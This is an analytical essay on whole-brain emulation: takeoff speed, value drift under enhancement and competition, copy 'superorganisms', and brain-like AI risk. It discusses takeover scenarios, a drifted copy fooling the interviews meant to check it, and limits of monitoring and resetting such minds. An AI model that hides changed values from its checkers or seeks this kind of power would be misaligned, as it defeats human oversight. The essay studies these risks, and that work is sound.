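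*Critical take on The Age of Em* suggests a reason for optimism about enhancing emulations. It argues that human brains organise themselves by applying a few general principles to generic hardware and incoming data. These principles are far simpler than the structures they produce, so anyone who knew them could build a generic human-like mind. If this is right, added cortex might organise itself too. It would also weaken Salamon's complaint that a brain resembles spaghetti code, because simple rules would have produced the tangle. But nobody has yet found these principles, and if engineers improved them and grew a new mind, they would have made a neuromorphic AI, not an enhanced copy of anyone.

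The most invasive option would connect the brain directly to other software, such as a calculator, a database or a trained AI model. An emulation would need no surgery, since a program can read from and write to its simulated neurons. Chalmers notes that even a better environment can extend a mind, as notebooks and computers already do. A direct link would save the time spent typing questions and reading answers. A link that did more would be harder to build, because two brains may represent the same idea with different patterns of activity. Each emulation would have to learn the new signals, much as people learn to use a new sense. The gain might be enormous if the attached software were powerful, but most of the extra intelligence would then belong to the software.

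### How quickly emulations could take off

Barrett and Baum distinguish takeoffs driven by more hardware, faster hardware and better software, each of which can be fast or slow. Emulations could clearly use more and faster hardware, so the dispute is mainly about software.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve itself explosively, but he didn't expect this of emulations. He placed them in the "modified-human family" and thought that changing the brain's design would be very hard without already having superhuman intelligence. Salamon's remark about spaghetti code and Eth's argument about the limits of the human architecture suggest the same conclusion.

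Shulman argued in the same debate that emulations could take off without anyone redesigning a mind. His argument begins when running an emulated engineer first becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. Until then, a project with a few thousand human employees has been making good progress. If a government now gave that project a large share of the country's server farms, the project could run millions of copies of its best engineers to work on making emulations even cheaper.

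He describes the feedback with three quantities. Let *s* be the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where *e* rises as the researchers learn more. In the short run *h* is fixed. Doubling *h* makes everything happen twice as fast, but whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how *e* responds to *s*. If efficiency rises in proportion to total research, it doubles at a steady rate. If it rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

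The speed of progress depends heavily on how much research improves the efficiency of emulation. As an invented example, suppose a project has done 30,000 researcher-years of work when it gets enough hardware for a million emulated researchers. If efficiency doubles whenever total research doubles, each doubling takes about eight days until some physical limit stops it. If efficiency grows only with the square root of total research, its first doubling takes about 22 days, the second 44 and the third 88. Even in this slower case, the same hardware would run eight times as many researchers after five months.

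Shulman's equation overstates how easily research can be sped up, because it treats a million researchers working for one day as equal to one researcher working for 2,700 years. Some research has to happen in sequence, and testing an emulation that uses less computation means running it long enough to see whether it stays sane. There must also be a limit to how little computation can support a human mind. Once emulations reached that limit, growth would depend on building more hardware.

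Hanson agreed that researchers would quickly find savings of several orders of magnitude. He expected further savings to be hard to find and to come mostly from many small improvements. He thought that no project would be much more than a year ahead and that the economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth, as it had when farming and industry began.

Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that a company using its own emulations for research gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so their labour isn't free, and that any rival with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that a company that alone knew how to make affordable emulations would get far more research for its money. This exchange is mainly about whether one company could gain a lead over its rivals. Emulations might become more efficient just as quickly in a competitive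 industry, and perhaps more quickly if companies' discoveries leaked.

Shulman has the better argument about the speed of the early gains, but the mechanism he describes lowers the cost of human minds without making them more intelligent. It could produce a vast population of excellent researchers within months. Those researchers would still need to edit brains successfully, or design an AI, before anyone met Chalmers's standard for superintelligence.

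### Hanson's assumption of small changes

Hanson's *The Age of Em* avoids much of this by assuming that emulations undergo only small modifications. Hanson needs something like this assumption because he uses present-day social science to predict how emulations would behave, and that science might not apply to heavily altered minds. The assumption rests on his view that human-level intelligence is complicated and hard to understand. Bayesian Investor's 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, counts the assumptions related to that view among the most uncertain in the book.

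Yudkowsky objected that the assumption doesn't fit the efficiency gains Hanson predicts. He argued that if engineers could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane, they would know enough to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the gains would come from removing unnecessary biological detail from the original emulation.

Engineers can discover that a detail doesn't matter without learning how the remaining details produce thought. But they would discover this by altering copies and testing how well the copies worked, which is most of an evolutionary search. A company that did this to cut costs would eventually find a change that made a copy smarter, and it would have a strong reason to keep it.

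Competition would then spread the enhancements. Shulman argues that small differences in productivity between emulations would lead to large differences in market share, because the more productive ones could outbid the rest for scarce hardware and drive them out. Hanson also expects strong selection in an emulation economy, but mainly among minds close to ordinary human ones. According to a critic who raised the matter with him, Hanson wasn't very confident that nobody would use evolutionary search to make emulations more intelligent, but he didn't expect the results to transform their society.

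Hanson's defenders also argue that if engineers could improve emulations by trial and error, they would probably understand intelligence well enough to build AI from scratch, so the AI would have come first. Critics reply that neither emulation nor trial and error requires that understanding. Today's AI seems to partly support both sides. Developers train capable networks without knowing in detail how they work, so people can evidently improve a mind without understanding it. But the systems they have improved this way are AI built from scratch, which arrived before emulations.

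### When an enhanced emulation stops being one

Suppose an emulated chemist upgrades herself one part at a time. She replaces her visual system with software that can read any image of a molecule. She replaces her memory with a database, her language areas with a trained model, and her planning with a program that considers thousands of options at once. Last, she replaces the circuits that determine what she wants. At every step she says she is still the same person and is glad she made the change. By the end, nothing from the scan is left, and she is a superintelligence made entirely by engineers.

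Barrett and Baum count an AI as a novel design if at least part of it isn't based on the human brain, and they describe neuromorphic AI as a partial brain emulation. By that standard, she would already move into another category when she replaces her visual system. Chalmers likewise stipulates that biological brains with added computer parts count as artificial.

These definitions make cases easy to sort, but they are not a very good guide to danger. An emulation with better eyes is about as trustworthy as she was before. The risk depends more on what supplies her abilities and what sets her goals. If she replaces her planning, the system resembles a person in charge of a superintelligent tool that she may not be able to control. If she then replaces her motives, nothing of the person remains to control it. If she changes her motives first, she could become dangerous while almost all of her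 brain is still a copy.

After thousands of rounds of evolutionary search, an emulation might contain no engineered part and still think nothing like the person whose brain it began as. It would be neither a copy of a person nor an AI built from scratch. Its makers would have less reason to trust it than they had to trust the original person, and they wouldn't have designed its goals.

In all these cases the second transition happens gradually, which has some advantages over launching a finished AI. Each upgrade is small enough to test against the previous version and to undo, and the person undergoing it can describe what has changed. But there is no obvious point at which to stop. Laws and safety reviews that apply to a new AI system might never apply to an employee who has improved her memory, and a company that refused the next upgrade would fall behind its rivals.

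The emulation stage might be short for the same reason. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion thread, hypothesizes that minds close to emulations would rapidly choose to become something else if they could. Some surely would, though people who value their identity might refuse for a long time. Similarly, Chalmers thinks that enhanced biological brains would be limited by their architecture and their slow biology, so people would eventually abandon the biological core or build wholly new systems. Emulations would escape the slow biology but keep the architecture until they replaced it.

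### Whether enhanced emulations would still build AI

Enhanced emulations would have less need for an AI designed from scratch but would be better able to build one. They would probably understand the danger better than people do now, and would have a lot to lose to a rival mind with unfamiliar goals.

Even unenhanced emulations might build superintelligence quickly. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine emulations that studied for a hundred subjective years in eight hours and then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. Shulman doubted they would need more than about a month to write a superhuman AI. In that month they would do more than 80 million years of work, and they could experiment on working copies of human minds. Chalmers argues more generally that even if a method such as emulation is not itself extendible, it would probably help its users find one that is.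 Intelligence enhancement would add to these advantages.

Some supporters of enhancement see it as a step toward building AI from scratch. In their plan, evolutionary search continues only until the copies are somewhat smarter than people, because each further round risks changing what they care about. The improved emulations then design a safe AI, if that looks easier than continuing the search. This might well be a better way to reach the second transition, but the transition would still happen.

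Emulations would not all become equally intelligent. Those that fell behind would have the strongest motive to take a shortcut, and building an AI might be one.

Much would depend on how far enhancement could go. Chalmers considers the possibility of diminishing returns, where a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to only about 21%, leaving emulations cleverer than the people they came from but nowhere near superintelligent. They would know that their own brains had almost no room left for improvement, and AI built from scratch would be the obvious thing to try next.

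## What happens to human values as emulations are modified and selected

Enhancing emulations looks safer than building AI from scratch because an emulation starts out wanting roughly what a person wants, whereas nobody knows how to reliably give a new AI its goals. An emulation would already love its family, feel guilty about cruelty and understand what people mean when they ask for help. If those motives survived every upgrade, the resulting superintelligence would care about people without anyone having to define "caring" for it.

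Value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about, could keep emulations from preserving human values in several ways. An edit that improves a mind's abilities may damage its values as a side effect. The people who agree to be scanned and altered may already have unusual values. Competition may then multiply the copies that care least about anything besides their work.

Whether an emulation starts out with human values depends on how faithful the copy is. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, built by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. Her settings begin as averages across their brains, and at first she hardly has beliefs or desires. Technicians adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles a dream or a psychosis,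 and for about another million before she is coherent. Because Emma is a composite, there is no original person whose values she ought to match. An emulation of one person could be compared with the original, but the first attempts might need a lot of similar adjustment.

### How small losses add up

Technicians who test copies only for programming skill won't notice if an edit also makes the copies slightly less kind. If each modification keeps a fraction *r* of what matters in a mind's values, then a fraction *r* to the power *n* remains after *n* modifications.

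| Kept at each step | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

At the speeds discussed earlier, an evolutionary search could finish 100 rounds in about 37 days and 1,000 in about a year. If each round lost 0.1% of the original values, no interview would detect the loss from a single round, but after a year little more than a third of those values would remain.

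The model is crude, and some of its assumptions are too pessimistic while others are too optimistic. It treats the size of the loss as known, but the same technicians would probably use the same methods every time, so their errors would be correlated. Suppose their method is equally likely to keep 99.9% or 98% of a mind's values at each step. After 100 steps, a mind has kept either 90% or 13% of its values. The average of 52% is better than the 35% that comes from applying the average loss 100 times, but no mind ends up near 52%.

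Errors can also push a mind's values in the same direction. If each edit pushed them in a random direction, many of the pushes would cancel, and 100 edits would typically move the values only ten times as far as one. But a search that rewards long hours would push in every round towards caring less about everything except work, and 100 of those pushes could move the values 100 times as far.

Saved copies of the original person could act as a safeguard by interviewing each modified copy, comparing its simulated neurons with their own, and rejecting changes they disliked. If they caught and reversed nine-tenths of the damage, a loss of 1% per step would become 0.1%, and the mind would keep about 90% of its values over 100 steps instead of about 37%. Unfortunately, they would miss the damage that was hardest to see. A copy that had stopped caring about other people would still remember how the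 original talked about them, and could probably pass an interview. The modified copies would also become more capable with each round, until the saved originals could no longer understand the minds they were inspecting. If each generation inspected the next, the gap in ability would stay small, but the inspectors' own values would have drifted too.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that checking that a new copy is identical to its source before running it would remove random copying errors. It wouldn't catch the side effects of enhancement, or of ordinary learning and growing up. Bostrom thinks preventing those might require a completely static society, without experiments or enhancement, which he finds undesirable in itself.

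In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that people might undo drift in advanced AI systems by resetting them to an earlier state. Resetting should also work for emulations, but it would erase someone's recent life. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual methods of making AI safe, such as confining it, monitoring it and changing its goals, could seriously wrong a mind that has interests of its own. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until people find an ethical way to do it. A society that accepted this argument would have to leave some drifted emulations as they were, unless they agreed to be reset.

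The losses might also shrink over time. Some supporters of evolutionary search propose long pauses between rounds, so that the improved minds can work out how to alter themselves with less damage. If the loss started at 1% per step and halved every ten steps, a mind would keep about 86% of its values however long the process went on. Pausing only works if the improved minds still want to protect the old values and their rivals also agree to wait.

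In the model, every change of values is a loss, but people's values change throughout their lives, and they usually approve of the changes. An enhanced emulation that cared about new things might simply have matured further. Its approval would be weak evidence of this, however, because it would already have the new values. The original person's opinion, given in advance, would be stronger evidence.

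### Who agrees to go first

Selection can shift values before anyone edits a brain. The first scans will probably destroy the brains they copy, and some will fail, so the first emulations would come from people willing to risk their lives on an untested procedure. The more scrupulous of them would then be reluctant to take part in an evolutionary search, because it would harm or kill some emulations.

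Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, would choose the first person to upload much as the first astronauts were chosen. They would accept only volunteers between the ages of 21 and 65 who understood the risks. They would exclude people with convictions for violent crime, people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, and the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. They would favour people who care about the welfare of others and have little desire for power. Finalists would live with one another and with the researchers for as long as practical, so that the researchers could see how they behave when they aren't trying to make a good impression. Ideally, the project would upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them turned out badly.

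Screening like this would probably remove the worst candidates, but it wouldn't settle Bostrom's doubt about what even a virtuous person would do with that much power. The application process is also deliberately long and tedious to discourage people with only a mild interest, so it favours those who most want to become emulations. One suggestion from online discussions is to scan people whose brains were frozen after death. They would have nothing to lose, so choosing them wouldn't favour daredevils, but it would favour the small group of people who pay for cryonics.

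The proposal also covers only the first few uploads. Once scanning became cheap, a company could choose people by its own criteria and copy whoever worked hardest.

### Competition and the things people value

Careful selection would fail if even a few emulations with very different values got through and multiplied faster. Suppose that 1% of emulations care only about making more of themselves, and that their numbers grow 10% faster than everyone else's each round of copying. They would be half the population after about 48 rounds and 99% of it after about 96. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, and adds that some people alive today would surely copy themselves freely and give up all leisure if that helped them spread.

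Bostrom describes two ways in which this could end badly. In the first, emulations begin to replace parts of their own minds with services they buy, such as a specialist module that does arithmetic better than they can, or a certified service that scans their goals and makes personal decisions for them. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to those that don't. The result may be an immensely rich society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. In the second, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because humour, love, games and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

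Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He wants to weaken the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards things people value. He gives several reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Emulations reproduce by copying, so they have no mates to impress, and an auditor could verify their abilities using fewer resources than it would take to display them through art.

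Assadi thinks that competition among digital minds could shift the world in directions that almost nobody would choose, as may have happened with farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they won most of the fights over territory. Digital minds might evolve more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. An employer might get equally good work from either kind of mind, so market competition alone would do little to favour the joyful ones.

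Emulations that saw the danger might still feel forced to continue. Sparrow (2015) warns in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if human enhancement kept improving quickly, each enhanced generation would risk losing out to the next. For emulations, a generation might last a few weeks. Shulman argues that if emulations that fall behind can't pay for the hardware they run on, competition could force nearly all of them to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values.

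Bayesian Investor's *ems evolve* (2017) is more optimistic. It argues that designers could make minds that enjoy work, and that the instructions for valuing fun would take up very little of a mind. Altering an existing emulation would probably make it only slightly more efficient, so the fastest emulations would have plenty of time to react. They might even be able to wait until bad emulations reached 1% of the population before suppressing them. The arithmetic supports this if the gains are small. With a 1% advantage instead of 10%, a group that started at 1% of the population would need about 460 rounds of copying to reach half. But the purpose of enhancement is to find large gains, and one large gain would remove most of that time.

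The post is less confident about values that disappear a little at a time. It imagines someone who repeatedly gives up a millionth of the features they care about to double the amount of everything that remains. If this person judges each deal by multiplying the number of features left by the amount of each, the first 999,998 deals look like improvements, the next breaks even, and only the last is bad. Stopping before the last deal would leave one feature in an enormous quantity. Nobody would need to act foolishly or maliciously for this to happen, and an authority that wanted to stop it would have to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough to notice a tiny omission.

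Bostrom suggests that governments could change the incentives by taxing emulations that outsource their minds and subsidising those that keep human interests. A country that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, so he concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution for long.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's paper describes how competition could produce something close to a singleton. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, the self-sacrificing groups of copies mentioned earlier, partly because they could rely on their members' loyalty. A group could save an emulation at a moment when it was loyal, test copies of it exhaustively in staged situations, and study its software directly. It could then run as many copies as it liked and delete each one after a short period of work, before its experiences could change its values.

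Emulations might accept deletion for several reasons. Some people think that survival depends on psychological continuity, so being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Other emulations might see deletion as a soldier sees death in a just war, and find it easier to accept if other copies can carry on their lives. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want them to care about one another, since it cares about all of them equally.

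Superorganisms would then spread through the market by outbidding less productive emulations for hardware. A superorganism could also keep the profits from an improvement without relying on copyright law, by limiting its own numbers. A country that banned superorganisms might lose its economic and military position within months if the world economy doubled every few weeks.

The danger to human values is clearest in Shulman's example of war. Two powers have weapons that would let either destroy the other in a first strike, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would strongly deter ordinary individuals from attacking. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved files as soon as it had built new hardware, so it would lose very little by attacking. It could also govern through identical officials, soldiers and police, restarted regularly from a saved state,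 who could watch every resident and never change their minds. They could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a totalitarian state permanently, depending on what the saved person wanted.

Shulman thinks this could also help prevent value drift. Emulations that formed a singleton would escape the competition that pushes them into risky alterations, and superorganisms that distrusted one another could use joint teams of loyal copies to enforce agreements. He advises choosing and cultivating the early emulations very carefully, so that whatever eventually takes control has reasonably human values.

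Hanson answered in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He grants that shared values help groups coordinate, but doubts that they help enough to be worth the effort on a large scale. Organisms are more unified than species, and small teams are more loyal than nations. He thinks this is because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which makes their values diverge. A mind's values may not be stored in a small, separate file that a group can easily copy and check, and finding and correcting every divergence might take a lot of resources.

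A further drawback of short-lived copies of a single emulation is that copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge their lessons into one mind. The best single all-rounder would probably do each task worse than a specialist. Hanson also argues that evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains instead. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end its life when it can no longer pay for itself. He accepts that emulations with the same training would cooperate a little better, which would make organisations somewhat larger, but he sees no reason for those organisations to cover the world.

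Hanson's examples show that loyalty weakens with scale in groups whose members can't return to a saved state, so they don't show that it would weaken in a police force restarted from the same file every morning. Such a force would learn little, as he says, but a dictator might accept that. His contracts also need someone to enforce them if a copy changes its mind and wants to live. One commenter on his post pointed out that obedience matters more than shared values. Copies with varied interests could still form a superorganism if each put the orders of one hierarchy above its own life.

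A superorganism could prevent day-to-day value drift by restarting its members from a saved mind, but each time it replaced that mind with an enhanced one, it would, like everyone else, risk the side effects described earlier. To avoid that risk to its values, it would have to stop improving.

### Partly good futures and cruel ones

Emulations whose values had drifted would probably fail less completely than AI built from scratch, at least as people often picture it. In that picture, the future is about as good as it could be if the designers get the AI's goals right, and if they get them wrong, the AI wipes people out in pursuit of something worthless. An emulation that had kept half of its concern for others might run a world much worse than people would have wanted but still far better than extinction.

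The model's percentages don't translate directly into percentages of a good future. An emulation that lost its sense of humour would be a smaller problem than one that lost its compassion and kept its ambition. Human minds also contain motives that an indifferent machine would lack, such as revenge, a taste for domination and the belief that certain people deserve to suffer. An AI that wanted people's atoms for something else would have no reason to keep them alive and miserable, but a human tyrant might have one. Critics of emulation add that owners of private servers could do whatever they liked to the emulations on them, who would have no means of rebelling.

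A small chance of a cruel future could outweigh a large chance of a mediocre one. In an invented example, the best future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, so an AI with an even chance of either has an expected score of 50. An emulation has a 90% chance of a future worth 60, which adds 54 to its expected score, and a 10% chance of a cruel future. If the cruel future scores below minus 40, the emulation's expected score is lower than the AI's. Many people would score a permanent tyranny that tortures its subjects far below that.

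The contrast between the two kinds of failure has also become less sharp, because today's AI models learn from human writing, and their mix of good and bad resembles human behaviour more than the old picture suggested. They might produce partly good futures, or pick up some human cruelty from that writing.

### Whether a faithful copy would be safe

Even if emulations kept their original values perfectly, they might not be trustworthy. *3. Uploading*, an online essay from late 2023, argues that having human values, as Stalin did, is very different from caring about the values of other humans. By this argument, people behave tolerably well because others with similar abilities can stop them, and laws designed for ordinary criminals would not restrain someone with superhuman abilities. The essay concludes that only a well-aligned superintelligent AI could police enhanced emulations, so people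 should solve AI alignment before uploading anyone, the reverse of the order emulation advocates propose. It rates uploading without solving alignment first as more dangerous than AI.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that people fall far short of those standards, while current models are nicer, more patient and more honest. He is discussing a person who uses AI to seize power, but the argument would apply equally to an emulation that enhanced itself.

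The online version of the essay includes the counterargument that human values may vary within a fairly narrow range, whereas an advanced AI's values are much more uncertain. A mind that seizes the world probably has worse values than average for its kind, and the worst AI could be far worse than the worst person. AI values could therefore be better than human values on average but worse in the cases where a takeover happens. One commenter recalled that participants in earlier debates had decided a human takeover was probably less bad than an AI takeover.

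None of these comparisons is quite about emulations. A project could choose whom to scan, which should give better odds than a random choice, but people who gain absolute power are seldom a random sample either. They usually had to want it badly, so the history of autocrats is also weak evidence here.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence, whether or not it goes rogue, is the power it provides, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. By that reasoning, a perfectly kind emulation could still cause a disaster by discovering something that others misused. Critics of uploading also worry about accidents, such as a physics experiment going wrong during a million subjective years. Supporters reply that a mind much more capable than ours should be better at judging risks. It probably would make any single decision more safely, but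 it would also make far more decisions, with much larger consequences.

Another reply to *3. Uploading* is that researchers with complete access to an emulation's brain could edit, monitor and control it, making it better aligned than an artificial network they barely understand. The commenter who proposed this called it dystopian and would accept it only to prevent extinction. The proposal also brings back the problem that Bradley and Saad raise, and every edit could cause further drift.

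Advocates of emulation mostly prefer to spread power. They would upload many people, enhance them slowly and at about the same rate, and rely on the majority to restrain anyone who behaved badly, much as societies do now. This avoids having to find one person who deserves absolute power. However, a group willing to abandon the human design, perhaps by building minds that hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, could overtake everyone who kept to the agreed pace.

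## Brain-like AI that comes out of emulation research

Emulation research could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows from brains without copying any person, before anyone has emulated a human. Copying a brain requires data about brains and an understanding of how neurons behave, and AI developers could use the same findings. According to Eth, Bostrom was so worried about producing neuromorphic AI by accident that he thought it might be better to promote AI built from scratch, even if emulation is the safer technology.

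### What an AI developer could take

An emulation needs a scan of a particular brain and a model of how neurons work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial network, the numbers that training sets. The neuron model supplies the rules by which the brain processes signals and changes with experience. An AI developer wants to know how brains learn, so the neuron model is much more useful to them than the scan, which records what one brain has learned.

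Neuroscientists have understood fairly well for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen over hours or how new ones form over weeks. Most simulations therefore keep the connections fixed. A copy of a person simulated this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could never form a new memory. It would hardly interest AI developers, who already have language models that are good at applying existing knowledge. They would be much more interested in the brain's rules for learning, since people learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs.

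To discover those rules, researchers would have to follow the same connections for hours or days in an intact brain, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. The memo suggests growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and measuring how their molecules have changed. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The rules are probably similar from person to person, so most of this would be a one-time cost. The result would be a catalogue of how each type of neuron learns, which is almost exactly what designers of neuromorphic AI would want.

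Partial simulations would help too, if they could learn. Someone with a working model of a patch of mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain, could enlarge it and train it on human tasks without emulating a whole mouse.

### Training networks to imitate brain activity

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Participants in online debates about emulation have suggested training networks to predict brain activity in the same way. The network would predict what the neurons in a recording do next and adjust itself whenever it was wrong. It might absorb some of the brain's knowledge and ways of reasoning, which could make later training on ordinary tasks much faster. Developers could pool fragments of recordings from many people and animals, so no individual would have to supply a complete one.

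Supporters of this idea expect emulation projects to produce the data even if that isn't their aim. Scanning will probably take decades to progress from insect-sized samples to monkey brains, and somebody will look for a use for the results in the meantime. One sceptic replied that evolution fitted the brain's architecture to biological neurons, so the same layout might not work well with artificial ones. He granted that a network trained on the brain activity itself could avoid this problem.

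In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a plan to upload human minds before 2040, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered a version that trains a giant network on brain recordings. She suspected that models on the scale of GPT-4 or its successor would be large enough and that the real obstacle was a shortage of good recordings. She also thought the result might be powerful but not reliably human, because it could match a brain's inputs and outputs through a different internal process and then behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Another participant thought brain activity would be slightly better to imitate than words, because it is closer to whatever produces the behaviour, but he expected a similar risk. An emulation assembled from measured parts would be more trustworthy, because its makers could predict its behaviour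 from physical causes instead of extrapolating from examples.

The shortage of detailed human brain recordings may be permanent. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record a human brain at single-cell resolution, for physical and ethical reasons. In that case, a network would have to learn from coarse human recordings and detailed animal ones, and infer the rest.

### If neuromorphic AI comes first

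Neuromorphic AI is easier to build than a brain emulation. Eth points out that designers of neuromorphic AI need only general principles of how the brain processes information. They can fill gaps in their understanding with any algorithm that does the same job. An emulation project that did this would have a weaker claim to have copied a person. Emulation also needs more computing power because it has to simulate more detail.

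Even if researchers had a complete map of one person's brain on the day they understood how brains learn, they would still have work to do before they could emulate it. Memories stored in living cells might not translate into a form that runs well on chips, and the map might lack something important, such as which genes were active in each cell. The emulated mind would also need a simulated body like the one it learned to control. The 2026 memo estimates that emulation would take at least about a year even with superintelligent help, because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature and nobody could safely skip tests on mice. A company that wanted neuromorphic AI would need only computers. Advocates of brain mapping therefore think emulation could at best come close to a tie, perhaps followed by a year or two of secrecy in which emulations exist and neuromorphic AI does not.

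If emulation research produced brain-like AI before it produced working emulations, no emulation civilization would ever form, and AI would probably arrive earlier than if nobody had tried to build emulations.

### If emulations come first

Emulations could experiment on working brains in ways no neuroscientist ever has. They could record every simulated neuron, switch off a region, see what the mind could no longer do, and then restore the region. They might therefore soon understand how brains learn, even if the people who built them did not.

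They would also have a strong commercial reason to find out. The memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It would run at no more than about five times human speed. At such prices, any owner would want to know which parts of the simulation are unnecessary. Removing surplus biological detail would make the same person cheaper to run, but also removing childhood memories, hunger and grief would turn the emulation into neuromorphic AI. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* goes furthest, hypothesizing that emulation will never be a recognizable stage in AI development because something more productive will follow almost immediately.

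The second transition would then lead to a system made from pieces of human brains. The emulations could compare each part of it with the same part of themselves, which could help them. But much of their earlier safety work might not apply to it. Researchers can prove theorems about a well-organised AI design, and emulations with centuries of subjective time might prove many. Nobody knows how to prove much about a disorganised system that evolution produced, or how to write a goal into it.

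Eth doubts that emulations would have to take this path. He thinks intelligent emulations might see the danger, and fast ones could wait for AI built from scratch. If the brain-like route takes 50 subjective years of research and the route from scratch takes 100, the extra 50 years would pass in 18 calendar days at 1,000 times human speed. At the memo's limit of five times human speed, they would take ten calendar years, and it would be much harder to persuade people to accept that delay.

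Even at the higher speed, the wait would be short only in calendar time. Every emulation would experience the full 50 years, and in any of those years a company could decide to stop waiting. The higher speed would also shorten only research that consists of thinking, not large training runs.

### Why Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous

Eth reports that in *Superintelligence* Bostrom rated neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulations or AI built from scratch. AI built from scratch may have a fairly orderly design, so engineers have some chance of aligning it with the values they choose. An emulation may be extremely messy, but it already has compassion and other human values, at least to the extent that the original person had them. Neuromorphic AI could be nearly as messy as an emulation and have no compassion.

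Eth turns the ranking into a curve by plotting expected safety against similarity to a human brain. The curve combines two effects, with messiness making an AI steadily harder to align as it becomes more brain-like, and human values appearing only when the likeness is very close. Expected safety falls and then climbs above where it started, so he calls this a J-curve.

He gives no numbers, but invented ones show how much of the path lies below the starting point. Let *x* be the likeness to a brain, from 0 to 1, and let the percentage chance of a good outcome be

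50 − 40*x* + 80*x*^10

An AI with no likeness scores 50 and a perfect emulation scores 90. In between, the score falls to a low of 24 at a likeness of about 0.72 and doesn't return to 50 until about 0.93. A project that started and stopped before that point would have done better not to start. These results depend on the tenth power, which represents the assumption that human values arrive late.

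However, a brain-like AI could resemble people in its abilities but not in its motives. One commenter on the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* separates the cortex from what he calls the "Steering Subsystem". In his view, the cortex is a large and fairly uniform learning machine, while the Steering Subsystem contains the basis of innate drives and consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with odd, specific jobs, such as tracking loneliness. A developer who copied only the cortex would get a mind that could learn almost anything but had no inborn reason to care about anyone.

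Neuroscientists could easily make that mistake. Those interested in AI mostly study the cortex. By the commenter's count, other laboratories carefully describe about ten of the steering groups each year, and at that rate the next thousand would take a century. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also complain that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

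A mind might keep some human motives if its designers copied the steering groups as well. They would still have to raise it, because an adult's values come from both years of experience and inborn drives. The mind could also turn out badly in the ways people do. A person can lack compassion and still have an otherwise ordinary, very capable brain, which suggests that a close copy could fail if it left out an important part.

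The memo gives evidence that character is easier to damage than ability. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably stay coherent while its personality gradually shifted, as it might under long-term medication. This supports the dip in the middle of Eth's curve, since rough copying would tend to preserve intelligence before kindness.

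The left end of the curve looks less certain than it did in 2017. That year, Eth described explicitly specifying values such as fairness or happiness for an AI as a Herculean task. Language models have since learned a workable idea of both from human writing, though understanding fairness doesn't guarantee acting fairly. If AI built from scratch now starts from a better position, neuromorphic AI looks worse by comparison, and an emulation has to be more faithful before it is worth the risk.

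### The case that emulation research does net harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be very valuable, because an emulated person could enhance themselves and perhaps stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. It objects to the research because work on the brain advances unevenly and in small steps, so somebody will be able to emulate parts of a person long before anyone can emulate a whole one. The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation. AI companies are better equipped than emulation researchers to profit from such parts, and what they build with them need not be human. By this argument, solving nearly every problem in emulation would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and most projects would stop in that range.

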